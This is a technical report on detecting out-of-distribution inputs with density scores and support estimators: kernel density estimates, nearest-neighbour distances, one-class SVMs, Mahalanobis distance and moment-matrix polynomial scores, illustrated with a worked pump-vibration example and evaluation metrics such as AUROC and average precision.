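# Density scores and support estimators for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

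## What it means to flag an unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the distribution that produced the model's training data (in-distribution) or not (out-of-distribution). The task exists because a classifier returns an answer for any input. A program that grades photographs of the retina will also grade a chest X-ray if given one. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) names chest X-rays, photographs of the outer eye and slit-lamp views (taken through an eye clinic's microscope) as images that can enter such a workflow by accident. Clinics take retinal photographs in a standard way, so these other images may be fairly easy to detect. Conditions in orchards are less controlled, and the apple-leaf disease classifier in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026)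 may also receive pictures of other crops, flowers or things that are not plants.

A detector is a test that runs alongside the classifier and flags unfamiliar inputs, so that the system can pass them to a person or decline to answer. Much the same problem is also called anomaly detection, novelty detection or open-set recognition. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) found that these fields share many methods and differ mostly in how researchers test them.

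The simplest detector would use the classifier's own confidence. Most classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns one raw score per class into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities only compare the known classes with each other, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, so an input can get a high probability without belonging to any of them. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network's average confidence in its chosen digit was 91%. A randomly chosen real digit still got higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes confident wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs as still common in modern models.

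Density scores and support estimators use the training data rather than the classifier's output. A density score measures how dense the training data is around the input. A support estimator fits a boundary around the region the data occupies and flags any input outside it.

### Density, support and level sets

Suppose a pump runs at two speeds and the input is a single number, the pump's vibration. At low speed the readings spread evenly between 0 and 2, and at high speed they spread evenly between 6 and 10. The pump spends 60% of its time at low speed and 40% at high speed, and it never produces a reading between 2 and 6.

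The distribution gives the probability of a reading in any range. The density is the probability per unit of vibration. In the lower clump, it is 0.6 over a width of 2, or 0.3. In the upper clump, it is 0.4 over a width of 4, or 0.1. It is zero everywhere else. The support is the smallest closed region that holds all of the probability, here the intervals from 0 to 2 and from 6 to 10, including the endpoints. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the support as the set of points with positive density, which for a distribution like this one differs at most at the endpoints.

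A density level set is the region where the density is above a chosen value τ. For the pump's readings, the level set includes both clumps at τ = 0.05 but only the lower clump at τ = 0.2. Ruff and colleagues also index level sets by probability. Their α-level set, for α between 0 and 1, is the smallest level set that holds at least 1 − α of the probability. At α = 0 this is the whole support, and as α approaches 1 it shrinks towards the peaks of the density.

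In practice the density is unknown, so the analyst must estimate either the density or the boundary from n training points, each a list of p numbers. A histogram would be enough for a vibration reading, where p is 1, but not for an image, where p is many thousands.

### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors give each input a score and flag the input if its score exceeds a threshold. In this report, a higher score always means a less familiar input. A typical score is the negative logarithm of the estimated density. Any other decreasing function of the density would rank inputs in the same order, so a method doesn't need the true density as long as it ranks inputs correctly.

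Setting the threshold requires only familiar data. Suppose the analyst holds back 1,000 training inputs, fits the detector on the rest, and scores the 1,000. Scores for the inputs used in fitting would be too low, since the detector has already adapted to them. A threshold just below the 50 highest held-out scores flags 5% of the held-out inputs. It should also flag about 5% of future familiar inputs, with a formal guarantee as long as they come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

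Flagging unfamiliar inputs has practical difficulties. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner. Its accuracy on the images it accepts is excellent, but it is no longer much use to the hospital. Clean sets of familiar data are also hard to obtain. Ruff and colleagues note that training data often contains unnoticed anomalies, such as readings from a machine that is already wearing out, and that these push the estimated boundary outwards.

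The 5% is a choice, which Ruff and colleagues call the level α. A larger α means a tighter boundary, with fewer missed anomalies and more false alarms. They suggest a high level where a miss has serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis or fraud detection, but note that false alarms accumulate in monitoring systems that process a continuous stream of data. The procedure does not set the share of unfamiliar inputs that go undetected. That share depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like, and the held-out data contains no information about them.

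### Rare inputs and inputs outside the data

A vibration reading of 8 has a third the density of a reading of 1. It is less typical, but the pump produces such readings whenever it runs at high speed. The pump never produces a reading of 4 in normal running. A density detector with τ at 0.2 flags both 8 and 4, while a support detector flags only 4.

Ruff and colleagues distinguish improbable members of the familiar distribution from inputs that come from a different distribution. If the familiar distribution is cats, a LaPerm, which is a rare breed, is an example of the first and a dog is an example of the second. They say essentially the same methods detect both, because both lie where the density of ordinary cats is low, and they use one word for both.

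In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) prefer to define unfamiliar inputs by the support. They argue that the task as usually stated has no single right answer, because no detector is best against every possible source of unfamiliar inputs. Recovering the support does have a single right answer, because any input outside it is out-of-distribution whatever process produced it, and the ideal detector flags exactly those inputs. This definition is exact, but whether it is the right meaning of "unfamiliar" is disputed.

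Flagging only inputs outside a distribution's support doesn't work for a Gaussian, because its density is positive everywhere and its support is the whole line. With a standard Gaussian, such a detector would pass a reading of one million. Yet about 95% of the probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96, as Ruff and colleagues point out, and a useful boundary has to be somewhere near there. So a support estimator also needs a cutoff. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues make the cutoff part of the problem. They look for a simple region such that a new input from the same distribution falls outside it with a probability no greater than a value fixed in advance. Despite the paper's title, they are therefore aiming for a region that can leave out a small part of the support.

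Density scores and support estimators can both end up estimating a density level set. Estimating the density amounts to estimating every level set at once and then picking one. Ruff and colleagues say this approach generally needs the most training data, but it also lets the analyst rank all inputs. Estimating a single boundary directly needs less data in principle, but in its simplest form it gives only a yes or no for each input.

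### The Mahalanobis distance

A much older and simpler score makes a useful baseline for both families. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance of an input from the mean of the data, measured in units of the data's spread in each direction:

$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, a p-by-p table that shows how far the data spreads along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. With one dimension, M is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With two uncorrelated dimensions whose standard deviations are 1 and 10, a point 5 units from the mean scores 5 if it lies along the narrow dimension and 0.5 if it lies along the wide one. If the data is Gaussian, points at equal Mahalanobis distance have equal density, and a threshold on the distance gives a density level set exactly.

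The pump's readings are not Gaussian, and the score fails badly on them. Their mean is 3.8, which lies in the gap, and their standard deviation is about 3.5. A reading of 4, which the pump never produces, scores 0.06, while an ordinary reading of 1 scores 0.79.

Class labels fix much of this. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes a version for neural networks in which each class has its own mean, all classes share one covariance matrix, and an input's score is its distance to the nearest class mean. (The paper uses the negative of the squared distance, which doesn't change which inputs are flagged.) With the two speeds as classes, the means are 1 and 8 and the shared standard deviation is about 0.86. The reading of 4 now scores 3.5, while the most extreme genuine reading, 10, scores 2.3. But a reading of 2.5, which is also in the gap, scores only 1.8 because the shared covariance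 is too large for the narrow clump. It is also too small for the wide clump.

The method is attractive because it needs no tuning. It requires one pass for the means, one for the covariance, and a threshold, which Müller and Hein set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. A more elaborate detector should outperform it to justify the extra work.

### Raw inputs and features

All of these scores are computed from a list of numbers, and the analyst can choose which list. It can be the raw input, such as the brightness of every pixel, or the features (also called the embedding), the vector a neural network uses to represent the input internally. Müller and Hein take the features from just before the layer that produces the class scores. For SwinV2-B, one of the image classifiers they study, that vector has 1,024 entries, while a 256-by-256 colour image has 196,608 pixel values.

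The choice of representation can matter more than the choice of detector. Ruff and colleagues observe that, in raw pixels, a white cat may lie closer to a dog with similar fur than to other cats. A detector that runs on pixels is then unlikely to flag the dog, but one that runs on a network's features may flag it if the network has learned to represent what distinguishes cats from dogs.

Density depends on the scale of measurement. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that simply stretching the axis can reverse which of two points has the higher density. The same can happen with the pump's vibration readings. On the original scale, the density is 0.3 at a reading of 1 and 0.1 at a reading of 8. If an engineer records the natural logarithm of the vibration instead, the density at the first reading is still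 0.3, but at the second it rises to 0.8 because the logarithm squeezes large readings together. The ranking reverses even though the physical events are the same, while the gap in the readings stays empty on both scales.

### Grading a detector

Researchers compare detectors by running them on a test set of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and measuring how well the scores separate the two.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Suppose four familiar inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3.5 and 6. The unfamiliar input scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

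*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, points out that AUROC covers every possible threshold, whereas a deployed detector uses only one. FPR95 instead measures the error rate on one class at a single threshold, where the detector gets 95% of the other class right, but the literature disagrees about which class is which. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) measures the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) measures the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it flags 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

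The two figures can differ widely. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar inputs. At the threshold that accepts 95 of the familiar inputs, it also accepts 30 unfamiliar ones, so the FPR95 in the first sense is 30%. To flag 95 of the unfamiliar inputs, the analyst has to lower the threshold until the detector also flags 60 familiar ones, so the FPR95 in the second sense is 60%. An analyst who has no unfamiliar examples can set only the first threshold.

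Neither AUROC nor FPR95 changes with the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in the test set, so both can hide a serious weakness. For example, if a test set has 1,000 familiar inputs and 10 unfamiliar ones, and 50 familiar inputs have the highest scores, followed by the 10 unfamiliar ones, the AUROC is 0.95. But someone who works down the list from the top meets 50 false alarms before the first unfamiliar input. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns of this effect and recommends measures based on precision for such cases.

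Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that are flagged. Average precision (AP) averages precision over all levels of recall by taking the mean of the precisions at each position in the ranked list where an unfamiliar input appears. If the only two unfamiliar inputs in a test rank first and third, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the AP is 0.83. In the example with 50 false alarms at the top, the AP is about 0.10, compared with roughly 0.01 for guessing.

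An AP figure therefore means little without the share of unfamiliar inputs in the test, and it also depends on which class the detector is meant to find. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on six subjects of Reuters news stories and tested whether its confidence could pick out stories on two other subjects. The AUROC was 92%. The area under the precision-recall curve, which AP estimates, rounded to 100% when the familiar stories were the ones to find. It was 56% for the unfamiliar stories, where guessing would have given 4.5%.

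## How kernel density estimates and nearest-neighbour distances trace the data

Suppose an engineer has six readings from the pump in normal running: 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8. Three new readings arrive: 1.5, 4 and 9.5. The pump produces readings from 0 to 2 and from 6 to 10, so only 4 is out-of-distribution. The engineer doesn't know those limits and has to judge the new readings from the six old ones.

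One early support estimator was the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point. For the six readings, this is the interval from 0 to 8, which wrongly accepts 4 and wrongly rejects 9.5. Vu, Bachoc and Pauwels (2020), in *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function*, note that convex hulls suit convex supports and that unions of balls were introduced for other shapes.

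### A ball on every training point

Devroye and Wise (1980), in *Detection of Abnormal Behavior Via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support*, put a ball of radius h on every training point and take the union of the balls as the support:

$$\hat S_h = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\,\{x : \|x-x_i\|\le h\}$$

On a line, each ball is an interval. With h = 1, the intervals around the six readings form two pieces, from −1 to 3 and from 5 to 9, and the detector flags both 4 and 9.5. With h = 1.75, the pieces run from −1.75 to 3.75 and from 4.25 to 9.75, so it flags only 4, which is correct. With h = 2, the pieces touch at 4, and the detector flags neither point.

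An input lies in the union of balls of radius h around the training points exactly when its nearest training point is at most h away. The union is therefore the same detector as a threshold of h on the nearest-neighbour distance. The new readings have nearest-neighbour distances of 0.5, 2 and 1.5. Only a radius of at least 1.5 and less than 2 excludes the reading of 4, whose distance is 2, and includes the other two.

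With more readings, the spaces between neighbours would be smaller, and a smaller radius would be enough. In theory, the radius should shrink towards zero as the number of readings n grows, but slowly enough that the balls still cover those spaces. The estimate then approaches the true support, though much more slowly in higher dimensions.

Under the union, an input counts as familiar if even one ball covers it, so a single faulty reading of 4 in the training data would make everything within h of it familiar. A natural fix is to count how many balls cover an input.

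### From balls to bumps

A kernel density estimate (KDE) does this counting in a more general way. It places a small bump on every training point and averages the bumps:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{n h^{p}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

The kernel K sets the shape of the bump, and the bandwidth h sets its width. K is never negative and integrates to one, so the estimate is itself a probability density.

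The simplest kernel is flat. Let V be the volume of a ball of radius 1, which is 2 on a line, π in the plane and 4π/3 in three dimensions. The flat kernel equals 1/V inside that ball and zero outside it. Each training point within h of the input then adds the same amount, and the formula becomes

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\text{number of training points within } h \text{ of } x}{n\,V\,h^{p}}$$

The estimated density at x is positive exactly when at least one training point lies within h of x, so the region of positive density is the union of balls of radius h around the training points. With h = 1.75, the reading of 1.5 has three training readings in range and an estimated density of 3/21, or 0.14. The reading of 9.5 has one in range and a density of 0.05, and the reading of 4 has none and a density of 0. An analyst who distrusts isolated training points can raise the threshold so that an input needs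 two or more neighbours in range.

Most users prefer a smooth kernel, usually the Gaussian:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{n\,(\sqrt{2\pi}\,h)^{p}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^{2}}{2h^{2}}\right)$$

A Gaussian bump is positive everywhere, so this estimate is too. Like the Gaussian distribution itself, it therefore needs a threshold above zero. But it ranks all inputs, including those far from any training point, which all get zero under the flat kernel.

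This advantage has a numerical limit. In double precision, the density rounds to zero for an input about 39 bandwidths from every training point. The KDE detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* adds a small constant to the density before taking the negative logarithm. This keeps the score finite, but all very remote inputs score about the same.

### Fixing the count and measuring the radius

The flat kernel fixes a radius and counts the training points inside it. The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) method fixes the count k and measures the radius r, which is the distance from the input to its k-th closest training point. The ball of that radius has volume V r^p and holds k of the n training points. Dividing the share of the data by the volume gives a density:

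$$\hat f_k(x)=\frac{k/n}{V\,r^{p}}=\frac{k}{n\,V\,r^{p}}$$

The values of k, n, V and p are the same for every input to a given detector, and only r varies. A larger r always means a lower estimated density, so r alone is enough to rank inputs by estimated density. Logarithms show this too, since −log f̂ is p log r plus a constant.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) use the kNN distance on a neural network's features directly, which avoids the awkward step of converting it to a density. They first scale every feature vector to length one, so the vectors lie on the surface of a sphere. The surface has one dimension fewer than the feature space, so the exponent in the density formula drops from p to p − 1. In one of their models, the features have 512 dimensions, and doubling the distance would divide the estimated density by 2 to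 the power 511, a number with 154 digits.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a threshold on r gives the same decisions as a threshold on the estimated probability that the input is in-distribution. They assume that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the region where the density of familiar data is low. Without some such assumption, a density estimate for familiar data cannot give the probability that an input is unfamiliar.

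The kNN formula gives a rather rough estimate of density. The estimate is infinite at every training point when k = 1, because the distance r is zero there. It also falls off so slowly far from the data that its integral over the whole space is infinite, whereas a density should integrate to one. Neither fault affects the ranking of inputs by distance.

At least k training points lie within distance h of an input exactly when the distance to its k-th nearest training point is at most h. A flat-kernel KDE that requires at least k points within radius h therefore draws the same boundary as a kNN detector with threshold h. Moving the threshold changes the required number of points at a fixed radius for the KDE, but changes the radius at a fixed number of points for the kNN detector.

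### Very narrow and very wide bandwidths

The bandwidth of a Gaussian KDE smooths the estimate and can also change the order in which the detector ranks inputs. The KDE reduces to one simpler score when the bandwidth is very small and to another when it is very large.

Take a narrow bandwidth first. Write r for the distance from an input to its nearest training point and d_i for its distance to training point i. The nearest point contributes the largest term in the sum, and there are n terms, so

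$$e^{-r^{2}/2h^{2}}\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-d_i^{2}/2h^{2}}\;\le\; n\,e^{-r^{2}/2h^{2}}$$

Now compare two inputs, A and B, where A has the nearer neighbour. Even in the worst case for A, its density is higher as long as

$$r_B^{2}-r_A^{2}\;>\;2h^{2}\ln n$$

The left side doesn't depend on h, and the right side goes to zero as h shrinks. For any two inputs with different nearest-neighbour distances, a small enough bandwidth therefore ranks them by that distance alone. For the readings of 9.5 and 4, the left side is 4 − 2.25, or 1.75, and n is 6, so any bandwidth below 0.70 is sure to give 9.5 the higher density.

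With a very wide bandwidth, all the exponents are close to zero. For small u, exp(−u) is approximately 1 − u, so the average of the exponential terms is approximately

$$1-\frac{1}{2h^{2}}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x-x_i\|^{2}$$

The average squared distance to the training points splits into two parts, where μ is the mean of the data:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x-x_i\|^{2}=\|x-\mu\|^{2}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-\mu\|^{2}$$

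The second part is the same for every input, so the KDE now ranks inputs by their distance from the mean, and nothing else about the shape of the data affects the ranking. If the analyst first rescales the data so that its covariance matrix is the identity, this distance is the Mahalanobis distance.

The old baseline is thus a KDE with an extremely wide bandwidth, and it fails on the pump because, as noted earlier, the mean falls in the gap. An intermediate bandwidth can do better. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, which injects nine kinds of anomaly into runs of a simulated lunar lander, a KDE had an average AUROC of 0.730, against 0.649 for the Mahalanobis distance. *OOD-RL-Bench* lists a badly chosen bandwidth and high dimension as the main weaknesses of the KDE.

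### Six readings, four verdicts

The scores of the three new readings can depend heavily on the tuning parameter. At h = 0.5, the reading of 4 is four bandwidths from its nearest neighbours, at 2 and 6. Each contributes exp(−8), or 0.00034, and the other four training readings contribute almost nothing. Dividing the total by nh√(2π), or 7.52, gives a density of 0.00009. The reading of 9.5 is three bandwidths from the training reading at 8, which contributes exp(−4.5), or 0.011, so the density at 9.5 is 0.0015.

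At h = 3, all six training readings contribute substantially to the density for the reading of 4. Their contributions are 0.41, 0.61, 0.80, 0.80, 0.61 and 0.41, which add up to 3.64. The divisor is now 45.1, so the density is 0.081.

The kNN distance uses the sorted distances from a point to the data. From 4, these are 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and from 9.5 they begin with 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

| New reading | KDE density, h = 0.5 | KDE density, h = 3 | kNN distance, k = 1 | kNN distance, k = 3 |
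|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (inside a clump) | 0.163 | 0.077 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 (in the gap) | 0.00009 | 0.081 | 2 | 3 |
| 9.5 (just past a clump) | 0.0015 | 0.048 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

A low density and a large distance both indicate an unfamiliar reading. The narrow KDE and the kNN distance at k = 1 both correctly rank 4 as the least familiar reading. At k = 3, the kNN distance ranks 9.5 as the least familiar, because its third neighbour is further away than that of 4. The wide KDE ranks 4 as the most familiar of the three, ahead of a reading in the middle of a clump. The mean of the six training readings is exactly 4, so the wide bandwidth gives 4 a high density even though the pump never produces that value.

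The KDE reverses the order of 4 and 9.5 at a bandwidth of about 1.2. The kNN distance does even worse with k = 4. Each clump has only three readings, so the fourth neighbour of 1.5 is across the gap at 6, 4.5 away, while the fourth neighbour of 4 is only 3 away.

The smallest k isn't necessarily the best choice. At k = 1, one faulty training reading in the gap would be enough to make 4 look familiar, and at k = 2 it would take two. The best k depends on the number of training points. Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with about 1,000 training images in each class. The best value was 1,000 when they searched the full training set and 10 when they searched a random 1% of it, which in both cases is roughly the number of images per class. This isn't a general rule, since they chose 50 for CIFAR-10, a set of small images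 with 5,000 per class.

### Choosing a bandwidth for anomalies

Statisticians usually choose a bandwidth that makes the density estimate accurate overall. Their standard measure is the mean integrated squared error, which is the expected squared difference between the estimated and true densities, integrated over the whole space. This measure gives very little weight to sparse regions, where a detector's threshold usually lies. For example, an estimate of 0.12 where the true density is 0.10 adds 0.0004 to the error per unit of length. An estimate of 0.002 where the true density is 0.001 adds only 0.000001, even though it is wrong by a factor of two.

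A less accurate density estimate can be better at detecting anomalies. In *Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, Kim and Scott (2011) used 15 data sets to compare a standard KDE with a variable one, whose bumps are wider on training points in sparse areas. The standard KDE matched the density of the ordinary data more closely on all 15, however many anomalies they mixed into the training data. When they used both estimates to detect anomalies, they found no significant difference with clean training data, but the variable KDE had significantly higher AUROC when there were 20 or more anomalies for every 100 ordinary points.

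For the ordinary KDE in those tests, Kim and Scott set the bandwidth to the median distance from a training point to its nearest neighbour. On the six pump readings this gives h = 1, which is narrow enough to rank the reading of 4 as the least familiar. Its density is 0.020, slightly below the 0.025 for 9.5.

In *When lookout sees crackle*, Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026) set the bandwidth for lookout, an algorithm that searches a data set for anomalies among its own points. They say they care more about the tails of the distribution than about the integrated squared error, and they derive the bandwidth from how the data points connect.

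Like the union of balls, the procedure places a ball on each point. All the balls start with radius zero and grow at the same rate. At first there are n separate pieces. Whenever two pieces touch, they merge, and the algorithm records the diameter of the balls. After n − 1 merges, only one piece remains. For the six readings, the recorded diameters are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, and the 4 comes from the merge across the gap. Topologists call these numbers the Rips death diameters.

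Lookout takes an upper quantile of this list, by default the 0.98 quantile, and uses its square root as the bandwidth h. With 1,000 readings in two clumps, there would be 999 merges and only one of them would cross the gap. The 0.98 quantile would then be one of the larger spacings within the clumps. The bumps are wide enough to cover the thinly populated edges of the ordinary data, and the width of the gap has no effect on them. (Six readings are too few for this. The 0.98 quantile comes out at about 3.8 and h at about 1.9, which is wide enough to rank 4 as more familiar than 9.5.)

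Because of the square root, changing the units changes the result. Multiplying all the readings by 100 multiplies the quantile by 100 but the bandwidth by only 10. By default, lookout first rescales and rotates the data using a robust estimate of the covariance matrix, which a few outliers cannot distort much. This standardizes the units and removes correlations between the variables.

An earlier version of lookout, from 2022, chose the bandwidth differently. It sorted the diameters, found the largest jump between consecutive values, and took the value just below the jump. On the six readings, this gives a sensible result of 1. But the anomalies affect where the largest jump occurs, so the points the algorithm is meant to detect can determine its bandwidth.

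Under the old rule, heavy tails may also keep a KDE from converging to the true density. A KDE converges if h goes to zero while n times h^p goes to infinity, so that the bumps get narrower but each still covers more and more training points. For Gaussian data, Hyndman and colleagues prove that even the largest merge diameter shrinks to zero as n grows. Heavy-tailed distributions keep producing isolated points far from the rest, which is called crackle. For one such distribution in three or more dimensions, they show that a diameter very near the top of the list exceeds 1 with a probability of more than a quarter, however large the sample. A fixed quantile below 1 avoids this because the isolated points make up a share of the data that shrinks to zero, and they prove that it gives a convergent estimate under mild conditions. Whether the old rule fails for heavy tails remains unproved.

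The bandwidth h that minimises the integrated squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(p+4)), whereas lookout's h shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(2p)). Lookout's bandwidth therefore shrinks more slowly in more than four dimensions and faster in fewer than four.

Once the bandwidth is set, lookout computes the density at each point without that point's own bump, which would otherwise make an isolated point look less isolated. For the six readings at h = 0.5, the bump on the reading at 0 supplies 88% of the estimated density there. The algorithm then takes the negative logarithm of the densities, fits a standard model of extreme values to the largest tenth of these values, and flags any point to which the model assigns a probability below 0.001.

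In simulations with two variables, the new version found more anomalies than the old one when the ordinary data was skewed and the anomalies came from a more spread-out version of the same distribution. The two versions performed alike on Gaussian data with a cluster of anomalies off to one side. The old version did slightly better on the largest samples when the anomalies lay just past the edge of skewed data. When the anomalies lay between two clumps of data, both versions found them, but the new version flagged more ordinary points as anomalies. The new version also changes the scaling and the model of extremes, so these results don't isolate the effect of the bandwidth.

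### Keeping only some of the bumps

An ordinary KDE gives each training point the same weight, 1/n, including any anomalies in the training data. Kim and Scott treat each kernel bump as a point in a space of functions, where the KDE is the mean of the bumps. Because outliers can shift a mean a long way, Kim and Scott replace the mean with a robust average, which gives a weighted KDE with smaller weights on outlying training points. This weighted KDE detected anomalies significantly better than the ordinary KDE when there were at least 20 contaminating points per 100 ordinary ones, but the ordinary KDE tended to do better on clean data.

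The one-class support vector machine (SVM), which Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000) present in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, is also a weighted KDE with a threshold, but most of its weights are zero. It accepts an input x if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,K(x,x_i)\;\ge\;\rho$$

where K(x, x_i) is a bump centred on training point i, usually Gaussian, and ρ is the threshold. In the version that Muñoz and Moguerza (2004) use in *One-Class Support Vector Machines and Density Estimation*, the algorithm chooses the weights to minimise

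$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_i\alpha_j K(x_i,x_j)\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le\alpha_i\le 1,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i=\nu n$$

The analyst sets the parameter ν (nu) between 0 and 1. The double sum is large when heavily weighted points lie close together, so minimizing it puts the weight on points far from the others, mostly at the edges of the data. Points well inside the estimated region get a weight of zero and drop out of the sum. Points on the boundary can have weights between 0 and 1, and points outside it have a weight of 1.

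The weights add up to νn and none exceeds 1, so at least νn points must have nonzero weight, and at most νn can have a weight of 1 and lie outside the boundary. With 1,000 training points and ν = 0.05, the method keeps at least 50 points and places at most 50 outside the boundary. For each new input, a detector that keeps a few dozen points adds up far fewer bumps than an ordinary KDE, which keeps all 1,000.

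For the six pump readings with h = 1 and ν = 0.5, the weights add up to 3. The solution puts about 0.75 on each of the readings at the ends of the two clumps (0, 2, 6 and 8) and nothing on the middle readings, 1 and 7. The threshold is about 0.85. The new reading of 1.5 scores 0.91 and passes, while 4 scores 0.20 and 9.5 scores 0.25, so the detector flags both. The ordinary KDE with this bandwidth ranks the three new readings in the same order.

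When ν is 1, the weights must add up to n and none can exceed 1, so every weight is exactly 1 and the sum is the ordinary KDE apart from a constant factor. Any threshold at or above the highest training score is then equally good for the optimisation, so the analyst has to set a usable one from held-out data. As ν decreases, the method moves from the full density estimate towards a boundary supported by a small number of points.

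The robust KDE gives the least weight to outlying training points, whereas the one-class SVM builds its boundary from the points at the edge and beyond. The cap on each weight limits how much any one of these points can contribute.

The one-class SVM also inherits the KDE's sensitivity to the bandwidth. Muñoz and Moguerza drew 2,000 points from a skewed distribution and used the method to estimate the region that holds the densest half of the probability. None of the five bandwidths they tried gave a region that contained the distribution's peak. They explain that the method centres its region on an average, which in skewed data lies away from the peak.

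They then took 389 images of the handwritten digit 3, added 20 images of the digit 4, and described each image by 64 numbers. With five bandwidths from a common rule of thumb, the method detected none of the 4s. With a much wider bandwidth, about 0.7 times the largest distance between any two images, it detected half. At that width, the exponent in the Gaussian never goes below −1 for any pair of images, so the score is already considerably closer to the distance from a weighted mean than it is at narrow bandwidths.

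## How polynomials and sums of squares draw the boundary of the data

KDEs, nearest-neighbour distances and one-class SVMs all compare a new input with stored training points. A polynomial detector instead summarizes the training data in the coefficients of one polynomial, so it doesn't need to store the points. It flags an input if the polynomial's value there is beyond a threshold.

On a line, for example, the polynomial x(x − 2)(x − 6)(x − 8) is zero or negative from 0 to 2 and from 6 to 8, and positive everywhere else, so it exactly describes the two clumps in the six pump readings. A polynomial of degree 2 can't do this, because it changes sign at most twice. In more dimensions, polynomials can describe rings, crescents and separate regions.

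The hard part is finding a suitable polynomial from the data. One approach computes it directly from averages over the training points. Another searches for the polynomial whose region has the smallest volume while still containing all the data.

### A score from the moment matrix

A monomial is a product of powers of the coordinates, such as x₁²x₂, which has degree 3. The direct approach starts with the vector v(x) of all monomials of degree at most d. With two coordinates and d = 2, this is

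$$v(x)=(1,\;x_1,\;x_2,\;x_1^2,\;x_1x_2,\;x_2^2)^{T}$$

In p dimensions, v(x) has C(p+d, d) entries, where C is the binomial coefficient. Here that is C(4, 2), or 6. The moment matrix M holds the average, over the n training points, of every product of two monomials:

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v(x_i)\,v(x_i)^{T}$$

The score of an input x is then

$$Q(x)=v(x)^{T}M^{-1}v(x)$$

Its reciprocal, 1/Q(x), is the Christoffel function, an old tool from approximation theory. Lasserre and Pauwels (2016), in *Sorting out typicality with the inverse moment matrix SOS polynomial*, noticed that the regions where Q is below a threshold closely follow the shape of a cloud of points, even at low degree. In one of their tests, 1,000 points lay close to a ring and another 40 were scattered over a larger square. With d = 8, the points far from the ring scored clearly higher than those near it.

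The six pump readings (0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8) are enough to see how this works. Their mean is 4. Let u be a reading minus 4, so the training values are −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4. The average of u² is 9.67 and the average of u⁴ is 117.67, while u and u³ average zero. For d = 2, the moment matrix is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&9.67\\0&9.67&0\\9.67&0&117.67\end{pmatrix}$$

and the score works out as

$$Q(u)=1+\frac{u^{2}}{9.67}+\frac{(u^{2}-9.67)^{2}}{24.22}$$

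The new readings 1.5, 4 and 9.5 score 2.1, 4.9 and 21.6 respectively. The highest training score is 4.3, at readings 0 and 8, so a threshold just above 4.3 passes 1.5 and flags 4 and 9.5. Flagging 4 is correct, but flagging 9.5 is a mistake because the pump does produce that reading.

With d = 1, only the first two terms remain, and the reading of 4 scores 1, the lowest possible value, because it lies at the mean. The squared term, added at degree 2, reveals the gap.

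### What follows from the formula

The score for the six readings is a sum of three squares, and every such score is a sum of squares. For any vector of coefficients c, the product cᵀMc is the average of the squared polynomial (cᵀv)² over the data, so it is never negative. If M has an inverse, the inverse has the same property, and the analyst can factor it as LᵀL for some matrix L. This gives

$$Q(x)=\lVert L\,v(x)\rVert^{2}$$

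which is a sum of C(p+d, d) squared polynomials, each of degree at most d before squaring. Q is therefore an SOS polynomial of degree 2d.

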